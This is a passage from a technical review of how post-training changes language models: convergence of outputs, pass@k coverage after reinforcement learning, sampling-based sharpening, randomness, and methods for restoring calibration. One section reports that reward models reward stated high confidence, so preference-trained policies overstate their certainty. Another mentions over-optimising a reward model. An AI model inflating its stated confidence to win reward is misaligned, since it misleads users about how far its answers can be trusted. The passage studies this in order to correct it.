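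Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, so using them as the baseline for these figures makes convergence look much greater than it is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

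Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models used a river. In the 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figure was 90.2%. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, though, and neither paper has a sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

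Rewording the request increased variety somewhat. Asking for a metaphor in the voice of a poet who avoids clichés made the embeddings more varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the effective number of ideas did not change significantly. Neither paper compares models before and after RLHF, so the similarity could equally come from shared web data or from training on one another's output.

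### Is a more probable text a better one?

Lowering the temperature or cutting off improbable tokens makes sense if more probable texts are better. Whether they are depends on which model's probabilities one uses and which texts one compares.

Tan and colleagues use the probability under the reference model and measure quality with the reward model. At the RLHF optimum,

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

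Over a large sample from the policy, the average log-probability under the policy is close to minus the policy's entropy, which is fixed. The averages of log π_ref(y) and r(y)/β must therefore add up to roughly a constant. If one large sample has a higher average log-probability under the reference model than another, it must have a lower average reward.

To test this, they generated 2,000 responses with each of the 25 sampling settings and resampled them to form many collections of text. Average log probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93 across collections, but the rank correlation across individual texts was positive, at 0.38. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose one setting produces texts with log probabilities of −50 and −150 and rewards of 2.0 and 0, and another produces texts with log probabilities of −60 and −160 and rewards of 2.2 and 0.2. Within each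 setting, the more probable text has the higher reward, but the setting with the higher average log probability has the lower average reward.

The figure of −0.93 is less certain than it looks, because the 50,000 resampled data points come from only 25 settings of one model. The proof also applies to samples from a single fixed policy, whose averages barely vary when the samples are large. Changing the temperature changes the distribution, so extending the result to that case takes further assumptions. A high reward also does not always mean high quality, since a policy can over-optimise its reward model.

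Zenn and Geiping use the model's own probability and measure correctness instead of reward. They tested eight decoding methods on base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, coding and instruction following. The answer depended on the comparison:

| What they compared | Did higher probability go with correctness? |
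|---|---|
| Answers to different questions in one benchmark | Usually, and most strongly on MATH500, a mathematics test |
| Different settings of one method | About as often not |
| Different methods | Not reliably |
| Repeated answers to one question | Not on average, except on MATH500 |

The first and last rows are consistent if answers to easy questions are shorter, more confident and more often correct than answers to hard ones. Probability then shows which questions are easy for the model. Among 32 answers to the same question, differences in probability may mostly reflect wording and length.

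In the first comparison, post-trained models mostly had positive correlations between probability and correctness. Base models' correlations were more mixed, and were negative on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Zenn and Geiping find this surprising, since base models are reputed to be better calibrated. But a correlation, like an AUROC, doesn't measure calibration, so a badly overconfident model can still have a high one. The strength of the link between probability and correctness also correlated with accuracy, at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones.

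They derive a formula that explains why sharpening helps on some tasks and not on others. If one raises whole-text probabilities to a power α, which here has nothing to do with raters, then

rate of change of accuracy with α = covariance of correctness and log p(y)

Sharpening improves accuracy on a question only if the correct answers tend to be the more probable ones. If the two B texts in the toy model are the correct ones, accuracy starts at 0.40. Squaring whole-text probabilities raises it to 0.42, but a token-level temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 0.31. If only A1 is correct, squaring whole-text probabilities lowers accuracy from 0.30 to 0.29, and the token-level temperature raises it to 0.35.

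The conference abstract of Zenn and Geiping's paper is more favourable to whole-text sharpening than the full version. The abstract reports that this method often produces texts that are both more likely and more correct than those from low-temperature sampling, while searching for the single most likely text often lowers correctness. The full version also reports that whole-text sharpening finds more likely answers, but that these are not always more correct and that no method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks.

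They also found that, in majority voting over repeated answers, giving more weight to more probable responses usually produced worse results than a simple count. A simple count already reflects probability because likely responses turn up more often, and it adds together all the different solutions that reach the same answer.

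## Does RLHF reduce capability compared with pretraining alone?

The answer depends on the capability. A post-trained model usually predicts arbitrary text less well than its base model and produces less varied output, but it is more likely to answer a question correctly on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it solves fewer problems than the base model when both get hundreds of attempts at each. Nearly all the evidence on that question comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which checks answers automatically, rather than from training on human preferences.

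### Predicting text and people

RLHF models predict human-written text less well than their base models do, and Li and colleagues found this even for conversations with assistants. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether this extends to predicting people's decisions. The study compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games, including bargaining, price negotiation and the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each decision, it took the model's probabilities for the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", rescaled them to add up to one, and correlated them with what people did.

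The base model's correlation was higher in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The prompt format explains only some of this difference. Base models still had the higher correlation five times as often as their counterparts when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat format.

The result reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models won about four times as often as pretrained models on single-round games and about twice as often on choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training moves predictions towards how people ought to behave. In single-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. People's real choices in these games correlate with that equilibrium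 at 0.62. Over many rounds, people retaliate and return favours, so predictions based on how they ought to behave are less accurate.

A count of wins doesn't show how large the differences were, and models from the same family are not independent tests. Overconfidence could explain part of the gap, because a correlation falls when probabilities become too extreme, but it would not explain why post-trained models did better on the simpler decisions. Post-training seems to reduce the ability to predict people in long interactions, though the comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning.

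### Answering correctly in one attempt

The phrase "alignment tax" refers to capability that a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. InstructGPT's developers met this problem in 2022, when RLHF lowered the model's scores on some public language-processing datasets. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes their remedy, which was to add a pretraining term to the RLHF objective:

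maximise: RLHF objective + γ · average of log π(z) over pretraining texts z

The new term is the pretraining log loss with its sign reversed. It trains the model to keep predicting human text while it learns to earn reward, and the coefficient γ sets the term's weight. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters still preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

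For GPT-4, OpenAI compared the base and RLHF models on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, although the same post-training made the model's answer probabilities much less calibrated. Some scores rose, such as the one on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test (from 57.5% to 67.5%), and others fell, such as the one on SAT mathematics (from 91.4% to 86.2%). These percentages are consistent with tests of 40 and 58 questions, in which case the RLHF model got four more questions right on the GRE and three fewer on the SAT. Chance could easily produce differences that small. OpenAI made no such comparison for free-response questions, because its method of sampling answers probably favoured the model that follows instructions.

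As of late 2026, developers train all the leading models further with reinforcement learning, which greatly improves single-attempt accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without supervised fine-tuning first. Its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 84.4% on MATH-500 and from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning caused the gain, since it was the only training between the two measurements.

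Some of the improvement from such training is only in how the model presents its answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly improved formatting. But when training continued for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model had learned more than the format.

Training aimed at good behaviour need not reduce capability either. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with data meant to teach beneficial traits. The resulting model scored 76.2% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 71.5% and 23.4% for a model that received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning.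 Both models had reinforcement learning, so the experiment is evidence about adding alignment data, but it doesn't compare reinforcement learning with pretraining alone.

A base model's score also depends heavily on how researchers test it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the quality and length of the solved examples in a prompt can substantially change base models' scores, and that these models often make formatting errors. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) therefore gives base models a decoding method designed to bring out step-by-step reasoning. Shapira and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that base models can beat their post-trained versions on reasoning benchmarks.

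Post-training clearly improves results for someone who asks a question normally and takes the first answer. GPT-4's exam results suggest that much of the improvement from preference training comes from making better use of what the base model learned in pretraining. Training with verifiable rewards does more to improve accuracy itself, at least in the subjects those rewards cover.

### Finding a correct answer among many

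If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score averages the probability of solving a problem in at least one of k attempts over all problems, and the model with the higher average can change as k grows. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 per attempt and another with probability 0.05. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second.

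| Attempts per problem | Base model, mean pass@k | RL-trained model, mean pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.687 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

The RL-trained model is better for a user who takes the first answer, but the base model is better with five or more attempts if there is a way to identify the correct answer.

Under the usual objective, with rewards of one and zero and β = 0.1, the optimal model would solve the second problem more than 99.9% of the time, up from 5%. A model that stops solving it has therefore failed to reach the optimum, and small samples make this failure likely. With eight attempts per problem in training, the base model fails all eight on the second problem 66% of the time. Those attempts then give GRPO no reward signal, because it compares rewards within the group and they are all equal. Meanwhile,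 training on the first problem keeps changing the weights that both problems share.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. All the training used verifiable rewards. The RL-trained models solved more problems at small k, but the original models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics and science benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Only the mathematics experiments started from base models, so only they compare reinforcement learning with pretraining alone.

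Loss of entropy explains part of the crossing. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. The drop is surprising if the penalty preserves variety, but GRPO's usual version of the penalty has a biased gradient, which may have contributed.

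Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the RL-trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. They measured the probability that the base model assigned to 16 of the RL-trained model's responses to each of two AIME problems, and found it quite high. Two problems are weak evidence for such a general claim. They also found that a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat the base model at every k, so the limit they describe applies to reinforcement learning and not to all further training.

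### Replies to the pass@k result

#### Longer training

Liu and colleagues replied with ProRL, which trained models for longer and on a wider range of tasks, because they suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before the models could explore properly. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters.

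In a more striking case, *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that a model solved none of a family of programming puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS in 128 attempts per problem, then solved the whole family after reinforcement learning in stages. On a single problem, 128 failures rule out only success rates above about 2.3%, but bad luck is a much less likely explanation for failure across the whole family. The result shows that reinforcement learning can add an ability, but it isn't a direct comparison with a base model, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned.

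When problems are easier, the base model can often already solve them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and got right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and with a single sample it solved them 23.5% of the time.

#### Scoring the reasoning

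Another objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a solution only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. The paper uses a language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every K up to 1,024.

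They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that a fifth of a model's solutions use correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use faulty reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.42. GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation, 0.494, which gives correct reasoning an average advantage of 0.97 and faulty reasoning −0.24. Training therefore favours correct reasoning whenever it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

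But guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. On rarely solved AIME problems, they found one for five of the six clear cases. They also saw the crossing in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Wen and colleagues checked their language-model judge by hand, but it may still make mistakes.

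#### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even while its pass@256 falls. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost one, so further training on that problem can't expand what the model can solve, but it can narrow the model's output and worsen its performance on other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

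They also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Part of the gain may be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 60% of the time, and the problem could then easily look newly solvable in the next test. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is more convincing evidence of a gain.

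The proposed method weights each problem by how much it could still add to coverage, and ignores problems that the model already solves often. The table shows percentages of problems solved.

| Benchmark and attempts | Base model | GRPO | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH-500, 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, 1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2025, 256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

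The weighted method kept most of the single-attempt improvement without losing coverage. At 256 attempts on AIME 2025, it led the base model by ten points, which is three problems because the test has only 30.

Other work fits this account. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that coverage loss falls mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, because training can settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a right one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a little help from a teacher on a few problems near the limit of what it can solve, and improves pass@256 more consistently than standard training. Model size may also matter. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that verifiable rewards build real reasoning ability in small models but mostly make large ones more efficient at sampling. It infers this from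 a smaller advantage at 32 billion parameters, which could also arise because larger models have less room to improve.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often reduces coverage at large k, but the loss results from how developers train the model and when they stop. The stronger claim that such training can't add new abilities no longer holds. None of these experiments used human-preference rewards. Preference training also narrows a model's output, so it could cause a similar loss, but its effect on pass@k needs to be measured separately.

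### Can sampling replace reinforcement learning?

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's likely solutions more likely, a better sampler might do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probabilities of whole texts to the fourth power. They approximate the sharpened distribution with a procedure called Metropolis–Hastings:

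1. Let the model write part of a solution.
2. Pick a random position and have the model rewrite everything after it.
3. Compare how probable the two versions are, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each.
4. Keep the new version if it scores higher. Otherwise, keep it only with a probability equal to the ratio of the scores.
5. Repeat about ten times, then extend the solution by another block.

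Suppose each proposal in the toy model is a complete text sampled at temperature 1. The procedure always accepts a move from A1 to B1, because B1 is more probable. It accepts the reverse move with probability (0.30/0.36)³, or 0.58. After many steps, it produces B1 51% of the time, A1 and A2 about 25% each, and B2 almost never, in proportion to the fourth powers of their probabilities.

Karan and Du compared this method with GRPO trained on mathematics problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

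| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, sharpened whole texts | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, sharpening the base model's distribution over whole texts achieved 87% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67%, so much of the apparent effect of reinforcement learning here comes from sampling the base model at an unfavourable setting. Sharpening did better than GRPO on programming, which GRPO's training had not covered. It also matched the base model's coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, at large k, where GRPO's levelled off.

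The method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by building up many candidate texts in parallel.

When Zhang and colleagues ran the sampler on the harder AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling, and sharpening made more responses end in repetition or without an answer. On the easier MATH-500, the sampler recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in the three models they tested. They sampled the base models at temperature 0.6, so their figures exclude the improvement from lowering the temperature alone.

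They then tried to find out what the sampler was missing. They let the base model write each solution, but whenever its most likely next token differed from the RL-trained model's, they inserted the RL-trained model's token. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Using the base model's most likely token at those positions helped much less.

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", one of the inserted tokens, was enough alone to recover 35% of the gain. But inserting other words that the RL-trained model favours by fixed rules did not work. Forcing "Wait" at typical places cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on stopping to check at the right time.

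With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of problems and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the RL-trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model useful choices that it could have made with less loss of variety. The RL-trained model is better than a sharpened copy of its base model, although the sharpened copy can perform similarly on easier problems.

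### Producing random and original output

Most benchmarks reward one correct answer, so they miss tasks where a good answer has to be unpredictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions. Three came from successive stages of the Tulu 3 recipe, and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

Each model was asked 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform, with a slight preference for 7. The post-trained models strongly preferred 7, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the post-trained models' answers were about ten times as far from uniform as the base models', or more. People have the same bias towards 7, so post-training seems to have strengthened a bias already in the data.

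Unpredictability helps in games where an opponent tries to guess the next move. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek (with seven hiding places) against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
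|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after verifiable rewards | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The Tulu rows show the effect of each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both made the model much easier to exploit at hide-and-seek, and DPO had the larger effect at rock-paper-scissors. The later training with verifiable rewards changed little. The models played at temperature 1 with no truncation, so the sampler did not cause these differences. Unlike the base models, post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

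West and Potts also had people compare short poems by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the final Tulu model on four topics. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics, for pleasantness on none and for overall preference on one. Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would do little to encourage originality. Four topics and five poems per model are too few to establish how large the difference is.

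This loss hardly matters for random numbers, because a model can call a program to generate them. It matters more for writing and for games that involve bluffing. There is strong evidence that post-training reduces capability on tasks like these, and part of the loss comes specifically from training on preferences.

### Are lost abilities erased or only unused?

An ability that seems lost after post-training is only unused if a different prompt or a little more training brings it back, but it has been erased if relearning it takes about as much training as learning it the first time.

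Prompting can recover some variety. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers at once, the 70-billion-parameter post-trained models used the numbers about as evenly as the base model did. But they did this by avoiding repeats, so their choices weren't independent. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average. The base model most often produced three, while the post-trained models most often produced none. Verbalized sampling also restores much of the lost variety in poems.

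Rewording the prompt helps much less with predicting people's behavior. Shapira and colleagues tried ten versions of the prompt on bargaining and negotiation, including one that asked the model to predict what a human would do. Base models still won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. The best evidence that some ability is lost remains that further training did not fully restore text prediction in Li and colleagues' RLHF models. But those models are old, and longer or better-chosen training might have closed the gap.

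Measurements inside the network suggest that reinforcement learning leaves much of the base model in place. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that verifiable rewards change a model's output distribution without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed a model's weights 10 to 100 times less than supervised fine-tuning or training on another model's solutions did. The changes were also unusually simple. When Cai and colleagues kept only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the base model, they recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance on average.

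A change this small and simple is unlikely to have overwritten most of what pretraining stored. But small changes to weights can have large effects on behaviour, and these experiments concern reasoning, not preference training. Most assistants also go through supervised fine-tuning, which changes the weights far more. A direct test would fine-tune an RLHF model on a task it has become worse at, such as predicting people's moves in long games, and count how many examples it needs to match its base model. If it needed only a few hundred, the model probably still had the ability.

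## Ways to keep or recover usable probabilities

If post-training leaves most of the base model's knowledge in place, developers may be able to recover usable probabilities from an assistant. They can correct the finished model, prompt it for a confidence estimate, change the reward or the training objective, or keep the base model for forecasts. Most of these methods are meant to match confidence to correctness, and only the base model still predicts how often people write a given text.

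### Correcting a finished model

The simplest repair is to divide all the logits by a single temperature. This never changes which token is most likely, so it doesn't reduce accuracy if the model always gives its top answer. It removed most of the miscalibration in Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF policies, but later results are mixed. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted a temperature to a general collection of instructions and responses, then tested three chat models on MMLU. The ECE fell by only 9% to 34%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, fitted a temperature to exam-style questions and reduced the ECE on similar questions by 42% to 60% in four other models.

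The models differ, but the choice of fitting data probably matters too. Xie and colleagues point out that only a few tokens in a response carry the answer or a fact, so a temperature fitted to every token mostly reflects how predictable the ordinary wording is.

Adaptive temperature scaling adds one small layer that takes the network's internal state as input and predicts a separate temperature for each token. If the model's top token matches the response in the training data, the loss rewards confidence in that token. Otherwise, the loss pulls the probabilities towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The layer therefore learns to flatten the distribution where the model is likely to be wrong. The table shows the ECE for two models.

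| Model and test | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

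The improvement is large in five of the six rows, although Xie and colleagues did not train the layer on these tests. When they used ordinary log loss instead, the ECE for Llama on MMLU was 0.226, so much of the benefit comes from the uniform target. But people don't choose tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, so the corrected probabilities are not forecasts of human text. For free responses, they used the average corrected probability of the tokens as the confidence, which can track correctness but isn't the probability of the response.

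Xiao and colleagues took four models already trained with RLHF or DPO and fine-tuned them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using log loss on the correct letter. The ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose slightly. The models stayed about as good at ordinary requests, winning 46% to 62% of comparisons with their earlier versions, as judged by GPT-4. On a test from outside the training data, though, a single temperature did at least as well for two of the four models.

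A second version of the training also used log loss on the text of the questions. For a Llama model, this raised accuracy from 62.3% to 83.4%, but the ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the first version. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a threshold, the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model of the same kind could reach. They argue that raising accuracy beyond this threshold makes calibration worse. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the threshold for a given network, so developers can find it only by experiment. Training on a calibration loss alone reduced the model to random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

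### Asking the model for its confidence

A user who can't see a model's logits can prompt it for a confidence estimate. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared this with sampling ten answers and using the share that gave the most common answer as the confidence. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. The table shows the ECE for GPT-4.

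| Test | Share of ten samples | One guess with a probability | Four guesses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking models to state their confidence often halved the calibration error, but on the two harder tests most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help. Stated confidence helped Llama 2 less consistently, and on SciQ Claude 1 was worse calibrated when it gave one guess with a probability than when its confidence was estimated from repeated samples.

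Much of the gain in calibration came from a change in the scale of the probabilities. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated probabilities were no better than those estimated from its sampled answers at separating questions it got right from those it got wrong. They were only slightly better on SciQ and clearly better on TruthfulQA.

These results are dated, since they describe models from 2023 whose developers had not published how they trained them to express confidence. RLHF can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and found that versions trained with PPO or DPO gave high ratings far more often than the same models before preference training.

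They traced this to the reward models. They took pairs of responses that people had compared, added a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence rating to each, and scored them with reward models. When two responses were identical except for the rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the more confident one, even if people had rejected that response. Training a policy on such a reward therefore encourages it to state high confidence in every answer.

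Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on responses people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other removes the stated confidence s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, scores the response without it, and adjusts the score r:

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − recent average reward) · (s − 0.5)

If a response scores 1 above the average, stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.8. Both repairs gave lower calibration error than ordinary PPO at similar accuracy. The first reduced the ECE of a Llama 3 8B model on grade-school maths problems by 6.4 percentage points. But the adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence, so the best confidence to state is always 0 or 1. This reward can teach a model to state low confidence in bad answers, but it doesn't train the model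 to state 70% for answers that are right 70% of the time.

More recent evidence also gives reason not to trust stated confidence without checking it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it worse calibrated in post-trained models than in base models. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence is unstable even in a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to report it. The model gave substantial probability to several different confidence ratings for a single answer, and it gave different ratings to responses that meant the same thing.

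### Proper scores as rewards

Suppose a model gives an answer that has probability p of being right, and states a confidence q. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is p whatever the value of q. Training on correctness alone therefore neither rewards nor penalizes stated confidence, so it does not correct a habit of claiming certainty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

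reward = correct − (q − correct)²

The expected penalty and its slope are

L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

dL/dq = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states exactly p. The expected penalty is then p(1 − p), and the total expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

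The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence, whereas a calibrated confidence of 70% incurs an average penalty of 0.21. Log loss causes the same problem even with the correctness term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The wrong answer gets the higher reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that combining the correctness term with a scoring rule works if the rule is suitably weighted and its penalty is bounded, as the Brier score's is.

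They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. They compared training on their reward with ordinary training on correctness.

| Test | Training reward | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
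| Six other tests | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other tests | Correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In both rows for ordinary training, the ECE equals the error rate and the AUROC is 0.50. A model that gave every answer 100% confidence would produce the same figures. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On unfamiliar tests, the calibration error halved but was still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

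Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 even without the analysis. The analysis accounts for most of the extra computation, since responses averaged 249 tokens with it and 113 without it. A separate classifier that judged the ordinary model's answers also had a low ECE on HotpotQA, 0.07, but it requires running a second large model.

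This method restores calibration to a number the model writes in its text. It does not align the model's probability of writing an answer with the chance that the answer is right, and the model may still give the same answer every time.

#### When the algorithm distorts the score

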